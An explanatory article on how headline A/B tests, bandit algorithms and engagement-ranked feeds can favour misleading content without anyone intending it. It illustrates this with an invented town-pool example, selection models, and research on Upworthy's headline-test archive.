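# Misleading Content Produced by A/B Testing and Engagement Optimization Without Human Intent

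## What is an A/B test, and how could one mislead by accident?

An A/B test is an experiment in which a company shows randomly chosen users different versions, or variants, of something, such as a headline, a checkout page or an advertisement, and compares what they do. A/B tests are one tool of engagement optimization, the wider practice of choosing or ranking content to increase a measured behavior such as clicks, shares, viewing time or return visits. Large technology firms run A/B tests routinely. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft ran over 20,000 experiments a year, though the companies count them differently.

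The winning variant sometimes misleads people, and this can happen without anyone intending it. Here is an invented example.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a town council votes to study whether to close the Elm Street swimming pool, with no decision due for a year. The local newspaper's reporter headlines the story "Council to study future of Elm Street pool". An editor wants something livelier and writes "Council moves to close Elm Street pool", which she considers a tighter version of the same news. Many readers will think the pool is closing.

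The newspaper's website tests both. For one hour the software assigns each visitor at random to one headline or the other, and 10,000 people see each. The first headline gets 300 clicks and the second gets 360. The click-through rate, which is clicks divided by the number of times the headline appeared, is 3.0 percent for the first and 3.6 percent for the second.

The comparison depends on random assignment. If the first headline had run in the morning and the second in the evening, the gap might only reflect differences between morning and evening readers. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains that randomization balances such factors between the groups, so apart from random noise, only the change itself can explain a difference.

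The gap could still be noise, so the newspaper runs a standard statistical test. If the two headlines were equally attractive, a gap of 0.6 points or more in either direction would turn up in a little under 2 percent of such experiments. The newspaper had decided in advance that if this figure was below 5 percent, it would show everyone the headline with the higher rate, so everyone now gets "Council moves to close Elm Street pool."

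The statistics here are sound, but the test showed only which headline gets more clicks. The extra 60 clicks might come from the stronger verb, or from parents who believed their children were about to lose the pool, and the click counts would look the same either way. To tell these apart, the newspaper would have to run a different, slower experiment in which it showed the headline to a few hundred people and asked them what the council had decided.

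Real newsrooms have run tests much like this. According to *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019), Yahoo gave each headline on its front page an equal share of traffic for a set period, then sent all later traffic to the best performer. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains records of 32,487 of the tests run from 2013 to 2015 by Upworthy, an American site that became famous for its headlines. Writers made several "packages" of headline and image for each article, about five per test, and the site showed them to visitors at random. Editors watched the clicks on a dashboard, decided when to stop the test, and chose which package to publish, sometimes not the one with the most clicks. The archive covers about 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks, or about 1.5 percent, but has no data on what readers came away believing.

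Randomization can also fail without anyone noticing. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Author Correction* that a fault in Upworthy's web cache had probably stopped the site from assigning headlines at random for about six months. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22 percent of the archive.

### Bandits

A fixed test has a cost, since half the visitors see the weaker headline until it ends. A bandit algorithm reduces the cost by moving traffic toward the leader while the test is still running. (The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine: a gambler facing a row of them has to split his coins between finding out which pays best and playing the one that seems to.)

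Chartbeat's *Thompson Sampling Methodology*, a help page from a company that sells audience measurement to publishers, describes a very simple form of testing. The software picks a variant at random 10 percent of the time and otherwise shows whichever is ahead. With two headlines, the leader gets 95 percent of the traffic, because it also gets half of the random picks.

Thompson sampling is a subtler method. For each visitor, the software draws a plausible click-through rate for every headline from the range that the data so far allow, then shows the headline with the highest draw. In the pool example, at the same rates, "moves to close" would win about 77 percent of the draws after 1,000 showings of each headline and about 99 percent after 10,000. The analytics firm Parse.ly sells a tool of this kind that takes up to ten headlines per article, according to its *How Headline Testing works*.

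*Getting Started with Content Testing and Bandito*, the manual for a testing tool in the publishing software Arc XP, shows the effect on human oversight most clearly. The tool, Bandito, uses two pieces of data: how often it has served each variant and how often people have clicked. It adds each variant's click-through rate to a score for how uncertain that rate still is, and shows the variant with the highest total. It declares a winner once one variant has led by a significant margin for five minutes. An editor can then make the winner the default, but this approval changes little because Bandito would end up sending nearly all traffic to that variant anyway.

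The manual also shows how to add a variant halfway through a test. In its example, two headlines about a match are already running when the user learns something that suggests a third, "Team A Cheated!", would do better. The accusation may well be true in the example, but Bandito would treat the headline the same way if it were false.

### Ranking models

Headline tests and headline bandits compare a handful of variants across a whole audience. A ranking model instead predicts how likely each user is to engage with each item, and sorts the items by that prediction. Social media feeds work this way. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that each time a user opens the main feed on X, formerly Twitter, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, then ranks them, filters them and mixes in advertisements.

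The ranking step is a weighted sum. In the description of its algorithm that accompanied a code release in May 2026, X (2026) lists fifteen actions whose probability the model predicts, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on a post, muting its author and reporting it. The score of a post is

score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + …

where P is the predicted probability that this user takes the action and w is the weight the company has put on it. Muting, blocking and reporting have negative weights.

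People choose the weights, and their choice affects which posts rank higher. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give three of the weights that X published in 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. An invented post with a 2 percent chance of a reply, 1 percent of a repost and 10 percent of a like would score 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33 on these three actions. A second post, with chances of 1, 5 and 20 percent, would score 0.135 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.285 and rank lower. Li and Gao report that X published a reply weight of 5.0 in August 2026. If the other two weights stayed the same, the first post would score 0.16 and the second 0.20, so the second would rank higher even though neither post had changed.

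The sum has no term for accuracy. A false post loses points if the model predicts that people will report it, and a separate filter removes spam and gore. But a reply saying "this is wrong" still counts as a reply, so a model trained on past replies will score a post higher if it is likely to draw such corrections. Outsiders cannot easily check how much this happens in practice. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in the code X released in 2025 where the running system depends on a model, list or setting that the release left out.

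### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A newspaper wants readers who find it worth coming back to, but it cannot measure that within an hour, so it counts clicks. Clicks are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what an organization or user cares about. Experimenters know they depend on proxies. Kohavi and colleagues write that a good success measure should capture long-term objectives but be measurable in a short experiment, which at the companies they describe usually means one or two weeks of data. They suggest visits per user as one component of such a measure, because people who come back more often have probably found the product useful.

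Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that once people optimize a proxy, it tends to stop tracking the goal it stands for. Before anyone tests headlines, a much-clicked story is probably one that readers wanted. After a thousand rounds of keeping the most-clicked headline, clicks also reflect everything else that makes people click, including false alarm. Computer scientists call a closely related problem "reward hacking". *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) lists it among the side effects of optimization systems in general and describes it as a system finding shortcuts to its goal.

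Companies often defend against this with a long-run holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version for months so that slow effects have time to appear. Another common defense is a guardrail metric, a second measure that can block a variant that wins on the main one. How well a guardrail works depends on what the company chooses to measure, and some guardrails can be overridden. *AgentX* (2026) describes an automated system for improving recommendation software in which a program reads the results of each A/B test and returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. If a change breaches a guardrail, the case goes to human review, and the change can still go through if its gain is large enough.

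### What counts as misleading

Misleading content is content likely to leave its ordinary audience with a false belief about something that matters to their choice, such as whether to click, buy, share or vote. Such content can be literally true: the council did, in a sense, move toward closing the pool. Literally false content isn't always misleading, since an obvious joke misleads hardly anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether anything can deceive without meaning to, but this definition works whichever side is right because it doesn't require intent.

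A dark pattern is an interface that uses deception, concealment or obstruction to lead users into choices they would not otherwise make. Dark patterns overlap with misleading content, but the two are not the same. A countdown clock on an offer that never expires gives shoppers a false belief, while a subscription that takes six screens to cancel may waste their time without misleading them.

A lot of content wins tests because it is attractive, emotional or annoying, which doesn't necessarily make it misleading. "Hundreds of children learned to swim here. Now the council is asking if it's worth the money" is emotional but accurate. "You won't believe what the council is studying" is irritating, and it is harder to say whether it misleads. It withholds the news, and it may also lead people to expect something more surprising than a feasibility study.

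Much of the research measures traits that are related to being misleading, rather than whether a post misleads. Some audits of X that Li and Gao cite found that the feed favors emotionally charged, toxic or divisive posts, any of which can be true. Li and Gao do study misinformation, but they label a post by the credibility of the website it links to, because fact-checkers haven't yet assessed new posts. This is a reasonable shortcut for a large dataset, but it classes an accurate story from a disreputable site as misinformation.

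### Who knew, and when

Blind selection means keeping what scores well without any person or program representing why it scores well. A headline bandit that counts clicks is a clear case. A large ranking model is less clear, because it may have learned which features of posts go along with replies, and it is debatable whether that amounts to representing why a post succeeds. The people running the tests often do not know why a version won either, given how badly they predict winners. Kohavi and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the promising ideas they tested failed to improve the intended measure, while a small change to ad titles at Bing, which staff had rated a low priority, was worth over $100 million a year.

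Approval gaming occurs when something scores well on people's clicks, ratings or choices without giving them what those signals are meant to indicate. The winning pool headline is an example if its extra clicks came from readers who thought the pool was closing. Nobody has to intend approval gaming or be aware of it, because blind selection can produce it.

How much people knew varies from case to case, but each case fits one of three levels of intent. The pool story can illustrate all three.

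- Unnoticed selection: a misleading variant wins and nobody involved recognizes that it misleads. The editor believes that "moves to close" is a fair summary, and the headline stays up.
- Knowing retention: a variant wins, someone learns that it misleads, and the organization keeps it. The reporter complains that the council voted only for a study, and the editor looks at the click-through rate and leaves the headline alone.
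- Intended deception: someone writes or chooses a variant because it will mislead. The editor knows that no closure is planned, and writes "moves to close" because frightened parents will click.

Real cases often move from unnoticed selection to knowing retention once somebody reads the test result, is surprised by it, and works out why that version won. This can take a long time because knowledge in a company is scattered. The reporter knows what the council decided and the analyst knows which headline won, but neither knows both. On a feed, the author and the platform may also differ in what they know: a user may post a lie intending to deceive, while the company whose model spreads it doesn't know it is false.

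Companies can also find it convenient to claim that they misled people by accident. Overdorf and colleagues object to treating the harms of optimization as accidents of poor design, because doing so rules out in advance the possibility that a company chose its objective knowing the harm it would cause. One of their examples is a lawsuit alleging that Facebook inflated its figures for the time users spent watching videos, by as much as 900 percent, to raise advertising revenue. In a dispute like that, dated evidence of who had read the wrong figure and what they did next says more about intent than the figure itself.

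## How can picking the best performer find deception?

A misleading headline can win a single test by luck. For misleading content to win more often than chance would predict, and for the problem to grow over time, four things have to happen.

1. The variants differ in how misleading they are. Of the two Elm Street headlines, only one overstated the vote.
2. The more misleading variants tend to score better on whatever the company measures.
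3. The company keeps the top scorer and drops the others.
4. Writers see what won and write more like it, so the next batch starts out a little more misleading.

Even if nobody copies the winners, they will on average be more misleading than the variants they beat. When writers do copy them, headlines become more misleading over time. Writers who copy a misleading winner may think they are learning to write livelier headlines. Natural selection works the same way, because animals differ, some differences help them leave more offspring, and offspring resemble their parents.

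### How big the effect is

Suppose researchers survey the readers of each headline and score its misleadingness by how far the readers' beliefs are from the facts. Suppose also that clicks and misleadingness are jointly normal, which roughly means that each follows a bell curve and the relationship between them is linear. Their correlation, r, is positive if more misleading headlines tend to get more clicks, negative if they tend to get fewer, and zero if the two are unrelated.

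If the newspaper tests n headlines and keeps the one with the most clicks, then

expected excess misleadingness of the winner = r × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely headlines usually spread around their average. The winner sits m(n) standard deviations above average in clicks, and each of those brings r standard deviations of misleadingness with it.

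For four headlines, m(n) is 1.03, and for 25 it is 1.97. If r is 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, the winner of four will on average be 0.31 standard deviations more misleading than the batch average, and the winner of 25 will be 0.59 more. These values correspond to about the 62nd and 72nd percentiles of misleadingness.

An editor would struggle to notice this because relatively honest headlines often win too. With four headlines per test, the winner is more misleading than a typical headline about 62 percent of the time.

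The effect adds up if writers learn from winners. Suppose the average headline in each new batch moves halfway toward the last winner in how misleading it is, and each batch is as varied as the one before. With four headlines per test, each round raises the average by about 0.15 standard deviations, and ten rounds raise it by about 1.5. The average headline is then as misleading as one at the 94th percentile of the original batch. Real drift would probably be slower, because imitation makes headlines more alike and readers stop believing headlines that exaggerate too much.

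If r is zero, there is no drift. Individual winners may still mislead, but a winner is as likely to be less misleading than its batch's mean as more. If r is −0.3, the same procedure favors honesty, and the winner of four will on average be 0.31 standard deviations less misleading than the mean of its batch. This could happen at a newspaper whose readers have learned to distrust its alarming headlines.

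r can be positive even if misleading people doesn't cause the clicks. Strong verbs might both attract readers and overstate the news, so selecting for clicks would also select for overstatement. In that case, an editor who wants to fix the problem could look for strong verbs that are accurate.

### The Price equation

Biologists have a general formula for this kind of change, which George Price derived while working on natural selection in London around 1970. Applied to headlines, it is

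change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is a headline's misleadingness, w is the number of headlines in the next batch that writers model on it, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when more misleading headlines get more copies. E is the average over the batch, and Δz is how much more misleading the copies are than the original.

Suppose writers model all four headlines in the next batch on the last winner. Then w is 4 for the winner and 0 for the rest, with an average of 1. The covariance equals the winner's misleadingness minus the batch average. This difference averages 0.31 in the example above. If the copies lose half of that excess, the second term is about −0.155. The two terms add up to about 0.15 per round, the same as in the simpler calculation.

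The equation separates the effect of selection from the effect of copying, which is its second term. That term becomes more negative when an editor tones down each imitation. Writers who exaggerate what they copy make it positive and speed up the drift. The equation holds whatever causes the covariance, so it can't predict whether misleading headlines will get more clicks. To apply it to a real newsroom, someone would have to score the losing headlines as well as the winners.

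### Is deception inevitable?

In *Deception by Design* (2020), the legal scholar Lauren Willis argues that when deceiving consumers is profitable, communications designed by "algorithms optimized only for profit will inevitably engage in deception." She adds that deception is easier online because businesses can exploit people's browsing habits, their illusion that they control the screen, and their moments of vulnerability.

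This statement has two explicit conditions, that deception pays and that profit is the only goal. Later in the same introduction, Willis leaves them out and calls deception "inevitable online". Her conclusion also requires, though she doesn't say so there, that the pool contains deceptive variants, the metric rewards them, nobody can veto them, and the test can detect the gain.

Picking the best performer can select a deceptive variant only if the pool contains one. If one variant in 20 misleads, a batch of four will contain at least one about 19 percent of the time, and a batch of 25 about 72 percent of the time. Writers overstate things by accident, and *Deception at Scale* (2025) found that dark patterns were prevalent in shopping-page components written by language models. A company that runs hundreds of tests will almost certainly include some misleading variants.

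There are reasons to expect the metrics used in A/B tests to reward misleading designs. A UK government review, *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm*, notes that people online may act faster, skim rather than read, and ignore much of what is on the page. These habits would make a false impression easier to create and harder to correct. Luguri and Strahilevitz, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, write that dark patterns are "presumably" spreading because companies' A/B tests have shown that they maximize profit. They can only presume this because the companies keep those tests secret. The spread of dark patterns is some evidence that they are profitable, but companies also copy each other's designs without testing them.

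Which version wins also depends on the metric. Willis writes about profit, but most tests measure a proxy for it over a week or two. Suppose a shop exaggerates how warm a coat is, which brings extra sales this week and extra refunds next month. The exaggeration wins a test that counts sales, even if it loses the shop money overall, but it may lose a test that counts sales minus refunds over three months. So a company can end up with unprofitable deception, and profitable deception won't win if the profits arrive after the test has ended.

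A deceptive version can win a test and stay in use if nobody vetoes it. Companies employ editors and lawyers who could do so, and deceiving customers is usually illegal. Hurwitz (2020), in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, argues that the worst dark patterns almost certainly break existing consumer protection law, and that regulators should use this law before writing broader rules. Willis agrees that the law prohibits deception but thinks it deters little. She writes that agencies lack resources and impose penalties that are too small, that a single competitor rarely gains enough from suing, and that consumers under-report deception and often can't sue because of the fine print.

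Even a reliable veto may only limit how far the drift goes. Suppose a lawyer blocks every headline that is more misleading than a set limit. If r is still positive among the remaining headlines, the newspaper will keep selecting the more misleading ones, and its headlines will move toward that limit. The lawyer also has to recognize that a headline is misleading, and nobody does when the selection is unnoticed.

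Many tests are too small to detect the gain from a misleading headline. Suppose the headline raises the click-through rate from 3.0 to 3.3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, the newspaper would have to show each headline about 53,000 times, over five times as many as in the Elm Street test.

That protects readers only if the newspaper keeps the old headline when the result is unclear. If it publishes whichever headline is ahead, noise slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Suppose the true click-through rates of headlines vary around 3 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With 10,000 showings of each headline, picking the leader produces about 87 percent of the drift that perfect measurement would. With 1,000 showings, it produces about 49 percent.

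How far Willis is right depends on what she means by "inevitably". If each test has a 1 percent chance of producing a misleading winner, a company that runs 1,000 independent tests is almost certain to get at least one, and large technology firms run more tests than that. If she means at least one misleading winner, she is right about any company that tests a lot and checks little. But the same company would expect only about ten, and her argument gives no reason to think that most of what a company publishes will be deceptive. The deceptive share depends on r and on how much writers copy, both of which have to be measured.

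### But didn't people write the variants?

Until recently, people wrote every headline in these tests. So one could object that any deception came from the writer, and the test only counted clicks.

The objection leaves out the effect of selection. Suppose 100 reporters each write four headlines in good faith, some overstating the news by mistake and others understating it. The newspaper tests each set of four and publishes the headline that gets the most clicks. If r is 0.3, the published headlines will on average be 0.31 standard deviations more misleading than the 400 they were chosen from. Each reporter is responsible for her own mistakes, but the newspaper caused this increase by choosing according to clicks. The manager who set that rule may never have seen any of the headlines.

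The reporters wrote the variants, and the rule selected among them. An investigator could estimate how much each contributed to the problem by scoring how misleading all the variants were, including the losers. If the losers were as misleading as the winners, the problem came from the reporters' writing, whereas if the winners were clearly more misleading, selection made it worse.

The objection still holds when a writer intends to deceive, because the test only gives her a larger audience. It also holds when a newspaper tests just two headlines. In that case m(n) is 0.56 and selection adds only 0.17 standard deviations at the same r, so nearly all of any deception comes from the writers.

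It also holds more strongly over time. A writer who studies 50 winning headlines in order to copy them may well work out that they won by overstating the news. If she then overstates on purpose, she is no longer supplying variation in good faith, even though she learned the trick from headlines picked by the newspaper's selection rule.

### When creators respond to the metric

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) uses game theory to study what happens when creators know what a platform rewards. In its model, two or more creators each make one item and decide how much effort to put into quality and how much into "gaming", such as writing a sensational headline. Both increase engagement, but gaming takes less effort to do so. Users like quality and dislike gaming. The platform shows each user the most engaging item among those worth the user's time, and creators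 benefit only when the platform shows their item.

In the paper's main example, a user's benefit from an item is

benefit = quality − gaming/t + α

where t is the user's tolerance for gaming and α is the benefit from an item that took no effort at all. Engagement is simply quality plus gaming. The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no creator can do better by changing only their own strategy.

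In the paper's model, quality and gaming rise together, at least when all users are alike and gaming takes some effort. Creators want to use as much gaming as they can, but they have to add enough quality to keep the user from leaving. If t and α are both 1, an item with 3 units of gaming needs 2 units of quality to bring the user's benefit up to zero.

The paper tests this with survey data in which 1,730 Twitter users described tweets from their feeds. It uses the apparent anger of a tweet's author as a proxy for gaming and the tweet's number of likes as a proxy for quality. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, and close to zero for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. This is weak support. Likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that angry tweets get more likes.

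The model's other results are less intuitive:

- When users are alike, making gaming more expensive lowers the average quality of what they consume. Creators still have to game in order to compete, and it now uses up more of their effort. The authors infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their metrics, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game them.
- Users who are alike can be worse off than if the platform picked items at random. Suppose gaming is free and α is 1. Under random picking, creators have no reason to put in any effort, so each user gets a benefit of 1. When the platform ranks by engagement, creators add gaming until the benefit falls to zero. When users differ in their tolerance, either system can come out ahead.
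- Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. The authors prove this for a case with two creators, free gaming and many different types of user. Each creator aims at a small part of the audience, which makes investing in quality less worthwhile.

However, nobody in this model is deceived. Users can see how much quality and gaming an item contains before they consume it, an acknowledged simplification, so they put up with clickbait knowingly. If they discovered the gaming only afterward, creators could presumably push users' benefit below zero, at least until users learned to stay away. The creators also know exactly what they are doing, so the model is most relevant to the later stages of the process, after writers have worked out what wins.

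### When a well-meaning platform misreads its users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes that a platform's only goal is to make users happy, but that it can observe only how long they stay.

They model each user as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a "system 2" that thinks ahead. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 could still benefit from more. There is also a probability p that system 1 goes straight on to the next item, whatever system 2 would prefer. The authors call p "moreishness", after the feeling of wanting one more potato chip. If v is the average value of an item and W is what the user could have gained by doing something else, then

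benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the time when the user is still getting something out of the visit, and the second covers the time when she has had enough but keeps scrolling. If she expects the total benefit to be negative, she doesn't visit at all. Here are some results with v = 3 and W = 1:

| Content | p | q | Session length (items) | Benefit to user |
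|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.67 | 0.50 | 4 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 0 |

In an A/B test that measured session length, more interesting content and more moreish content would appear equally successful. Both double the session from two items to four, but the more interesting content doubles the user's benefit while the more moreish content halves it. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions get longer until the benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point the user abruptly quits, with no earlier sign of this in the platform's data.

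Engagement isn't always a bad guide in this model. When the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, such as a series of long instructional videos when one short one would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement does users little harm. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v always stays within 0.05 of 3, and the best content produces sessions of two items, users lose at most 0.36 out of a benefit of about 4.

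As in the clickbait model, nobody holds a false belief. System 2 correctly predicts what a visit will be like and sometimes chooses to go anyway. But like a newspaper that doesn't know its own r, the platform can't tell from engagement data alone whether more engagement is good for users, because that depends on the content available.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users questions such as how long they had wanted to stay. For the more moreish content in the table, users would say they had wanted two items on average, while the platform would have recorded four. Surveys produce far less data than clicks do, so the researchers propose using surveys mainly to check whether maximizing engagement is safe.

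## Did headline testing favor misleading headlines?

Calculating r, the correlation between how misleading headlines are and how many clicks they get, requires more than click counts. Upworthy left the largest public record of headline tests, and researchers have used it to study which words attract clicks and whether vagueness helps. None of the main studies rated the headlines as accurate or misleading, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether testing favored misleading headlines.

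### How Upworthy chose its headlines

Upworthy launched in 2012 to draw large audiences to what it called "stuff that matters". According to Matias and colleagues, its staff looked for promising material elsewhere online and repackaged it with new headlines and images. In one early success, the founders changed a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is ...". The video drew 17 million views (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025, *When curiosity gaps backfire*). The new caption was true, since Wahls has two mothers, but it left out his name and what he said. Upworthy called this technique the curiosity gap. The headline tells readers enough to interest them, and they have to click to learn the rest.

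Upworthy's staff had to write about 25 headlines for every story. Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023) quotes a 2012 slide deck in which Upworthy promised them that, after many bad attempts, "#25 will be a gift from the headline gods". Editors tested only the few they thought strongest, an average of 4.3 per story, so they used clicks only to choose among headlines they had already selected.

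The editors' dashboard displayed a score labeled "significance" next to the clicks. The score compared each package's click-through rate with those of earlier packages on the same pages, and engineers kept changing the formula. Despite its name, the score didn't test whether one headline had beaten another. Editors who disliked all the results could write new headlines and test again.

The site became known for emotional headlines, often two full sentences long, that left out a crucial fact. The staff withheld that fact deliberately, but the test records don't show whether they knew that any particular headline gave readers a false belief.

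### Backlash and attention minutes

By the end of 2013, Facebook users were sharing Upworthy's articles more often than those of all mainstream American media combined, according to Matias and colleagues. Many publishers copied its headlines, and some complained about its success.

On February 6, 2014, Upworthy announced that it would judge itself mainly by "attention minutes", the time readers actively spent with its content. Nieman Lab's *You won't believe Upworthy's new way of measuring audience engagement* (2014) reports that the company said it had grown frustrated with existing measures the previous autumn. Google Analytics had at one point put the average visit at an implausible 21 minutes. Contently's *Why Brands Need to Pay Attention to Upworthy's Battle With Facebook* (2014) suggests that Upworthy made the change because its traffic had dropped and it may have expected bad publicity.

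Upworthy's *Implementing Attention Minutes, Part 1* (2014) explains how the company measured attention. Time on a page counts if the tab is in focus and the reader has clicked, scrolled, touched the screen or moved the mouse within a set time, which is five seconds in the published code. Time also counts whenever a video is playing, so a video left running in a forgotten tab would still count.

Digiday reports that Upworthy used its attention data to answer critics who called its headlines clickbait, arguing that people who had been tricked into clicking would not have stayed so long. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Why you should pay attention to Upworthy measuring engagement in 'attention minutes'* (2014), Parse.ly's marketing director said that a post with many views but little attention and few returning readers might have a misleading headline. That check would work when disappointed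 readers leave at once, but it could miss a case like Elm Street, where worried parents might read every word to find out when their pool was closing. Attention minutes also don't count people who read a headline without clicking, and more than 98 percent of the showings in Upworthy's tests ended without a click.

The new measure doesn't seem to have replaced clicks in the headline tests. The archive of those tests runs until April 2015, over a year after the announcement, and clicks are the only outcome it records.

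In March 2015, Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologized for the site's outsized success ("sorry we kind of broke the internet last year") and promised to change. Facebook later reduced the reach of headlines in Upworthy's style. Upworthy now says it has stopped testing multiple headlines, partly because of what it learned from its earlier staff's reliance on data.

### The archive and its faulty months

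Upworthy merged in 2017 with another media company, Good Worldwide, which gave researchers the test data. The Upworthy Research Archive covers January 24, 2013 to April 30, 2015. It contains 32,487 tests comparing 150,817 packages, plus 78,232 packages that Upworthy never tested, many of them rejected drafts.

The randomization fault that affected 22 percent of the tests lasted from June 25, 2013 to January 10, 2014. Two outside researchers, Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson, flagged the problem after headlines within some tests turned out to have been shown unequal numbers of times. According to Matias (2024), the likely cause was a cache, a store of ready-made page copies that Upworthy used to handle surges of visitors. The website picked headlines at random, but the cache seems to have saved one version and served it to everyone until that copy expired, then fetched another. As a result,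 lunchtime readers might have seen one headline and afternoon readers its rival.

A higher click-through rate in those months may therefore reflect who was visiting, and the archive's creators advise against using these tests to study cause and effect. They asked the seven teams that had already published such studies to redo their analyses without the suspect tests, and no finding changed materially. About 25,000 sound tests remained, enough that the faulty ones had little effect on the original results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) had compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, and its results were nearly identical after the reanalysis.

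In the second half of 2013, while Upworthy was becoming famous, its editors were choosing headlines based partly on differences between the audiences that saw each one. This probably made their selection noisier, which would have slowed any drift toward misleading headlines.

### Which words won

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, tested whether negative words attract clicks. They registered their hypotheses in advance, then obtained 22,743 of Upworthy's experiments with about 105,000 variants. After they merged duplicates and removed tests in which the headline never changed, 12,448 experiments and 53,699 headlines remained. Software counted the positive and negative words in each headline using a standard dictionary. Every comparison was between headlines for the same story, so the results don't merely reflect readers' interest in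 grim news.

For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise Upworthy's average rate from 1.39 percent to about 1.42 percent.

*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 43,932 Upworthy headlines and found that references to social groups added to the effect of negativity.

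| Feature of the headline | Effect on clicks | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Negative words | Up | Robertson and colleagues |
| Sad words | Up | Robertson and colleagues |
| Joyful words | Down | Robertson and colleagues |
| Fearful words | Down | Robertson and colleagues |
| Angry words | No clear effect | Robertson and colleagues |
| Moral words | Down | Robertson and colleagues |
| "I", "she", "they" and similar pronouns | Up | Gligorić and colleagues |
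| "We", "us" and similar pronouns | Down | Gligorić and colleagues |
| References to social groups | Up | Rasmussen and colleagues |

Robertson and colleagues had expected fear and anger to attract clicks. Their result for fear is mild evidence that alarming people doesn't reliably win headline tests, although a headline such as "Council moves to close Elm Street pool" can alarm readers without using a fearful word.

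Upworthy's editors could hardly have spotted these patterns in a single test. The average package was shown about 3,600 times, so chance alone would typically move its click-through rate up or down by about 0.2 percentage points. One negative word raises the rate by only about 0.03 points. To detect that effect reliably, Upworthy would have had to show each headline about 2 million times. But by picking the leader in thousands of tests, the editors would still have slightly favored negative words without realizing it.

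In its published reply to the study, Upworthy argued that headlines from a decade ago are weak evidence about readers today, that the effects were modest, and that a negative word doesn't make a headline negative. One of its examples was "5 times Jimmy Carter proved the haters wrong", which contains two negative words but is cheerful. The last objection is a good one. Robertson and colleagues got similar results with two other dictionaries, but those also score words without accounting for the meaning of the sentence.

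One test in the paper shows that a negative headline need not be deceptive. Upworthy tried four headlines for a story about pranksters who had set up a fake agency to mock attitudes toward immigrants. The headline that called the agency fake won, with a click-through rate of 0.65 percent. The headline that came last, at 0.41 percent, began "A New Agency Wants To Get Rid Of All Our Favorite Superheroes". Some people who saw only that headline may have thought the agency was real, though the writer went on to mention having laughed. The dictionary counts "fake" and "ridiculous" as negative words, so the clearest headline was also the most negative. The test therefore counts as evidence that negativity wins, even though the headline most likely to mislead got the fewest clicks.

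### Does clickbait reliably win?

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine earlier results on curiosity-gap headlines from laboratory and field experiments. Such headlines did worse than plain summaries in three of the results and better in two, and the other four were inconclusive. The two researchers suspected that a headline's performance depends on how much it leaves out, and that the results conflicted because the experiments had instead sorted headlines into "clickbait" and "not clickbait".

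They scored headlines for concreteness, using ratings that other researchers had collected for 40,000 English words and phrases. "Tomato" scores 5, the maximum, and "idea" scores 1.62. A headline's score is the average of its words' scores, and names of people, places and organizations count as 5. The scores correlated reasonably well (0.61) with the judgments of 176 people who rated a sample of headlines.

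Across 8,977 experiments, vagueness increased clicks only up to a point. In 8.7 percent of tests, the headlines were so vague on average that a more concrete one tended to get more clicks. In 50.9 percent, they were concrete enough that a vaguer one tended to get more clicks, and in the rest concreteness made no clear difference. The effects were modest even at the extremes. At the vaguest extreme, the predicted click-through rate was 0.91 percent for a relatively concrete headline and 0.86 percent for a relatively vague one. At the most concrete extreme, it was 1.06 percent for the more concrete headline and 1.17 percent for the vaguer one.

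So Upworthy's tests would often have rewarded withholding information, but a writer who kept making headlines vaguer would eventually have lost clicks. The point at which vagueness starts to lose clicks may be different elsewhere, since Upworthy's readers had chosen a site famous for this style. Vagueness also doesn't reliably indicate deception. "Council moves to close Elm Street pool" is hardly vaguer than "Council to study future of Elm Street pool", but only the first misstates the vote.

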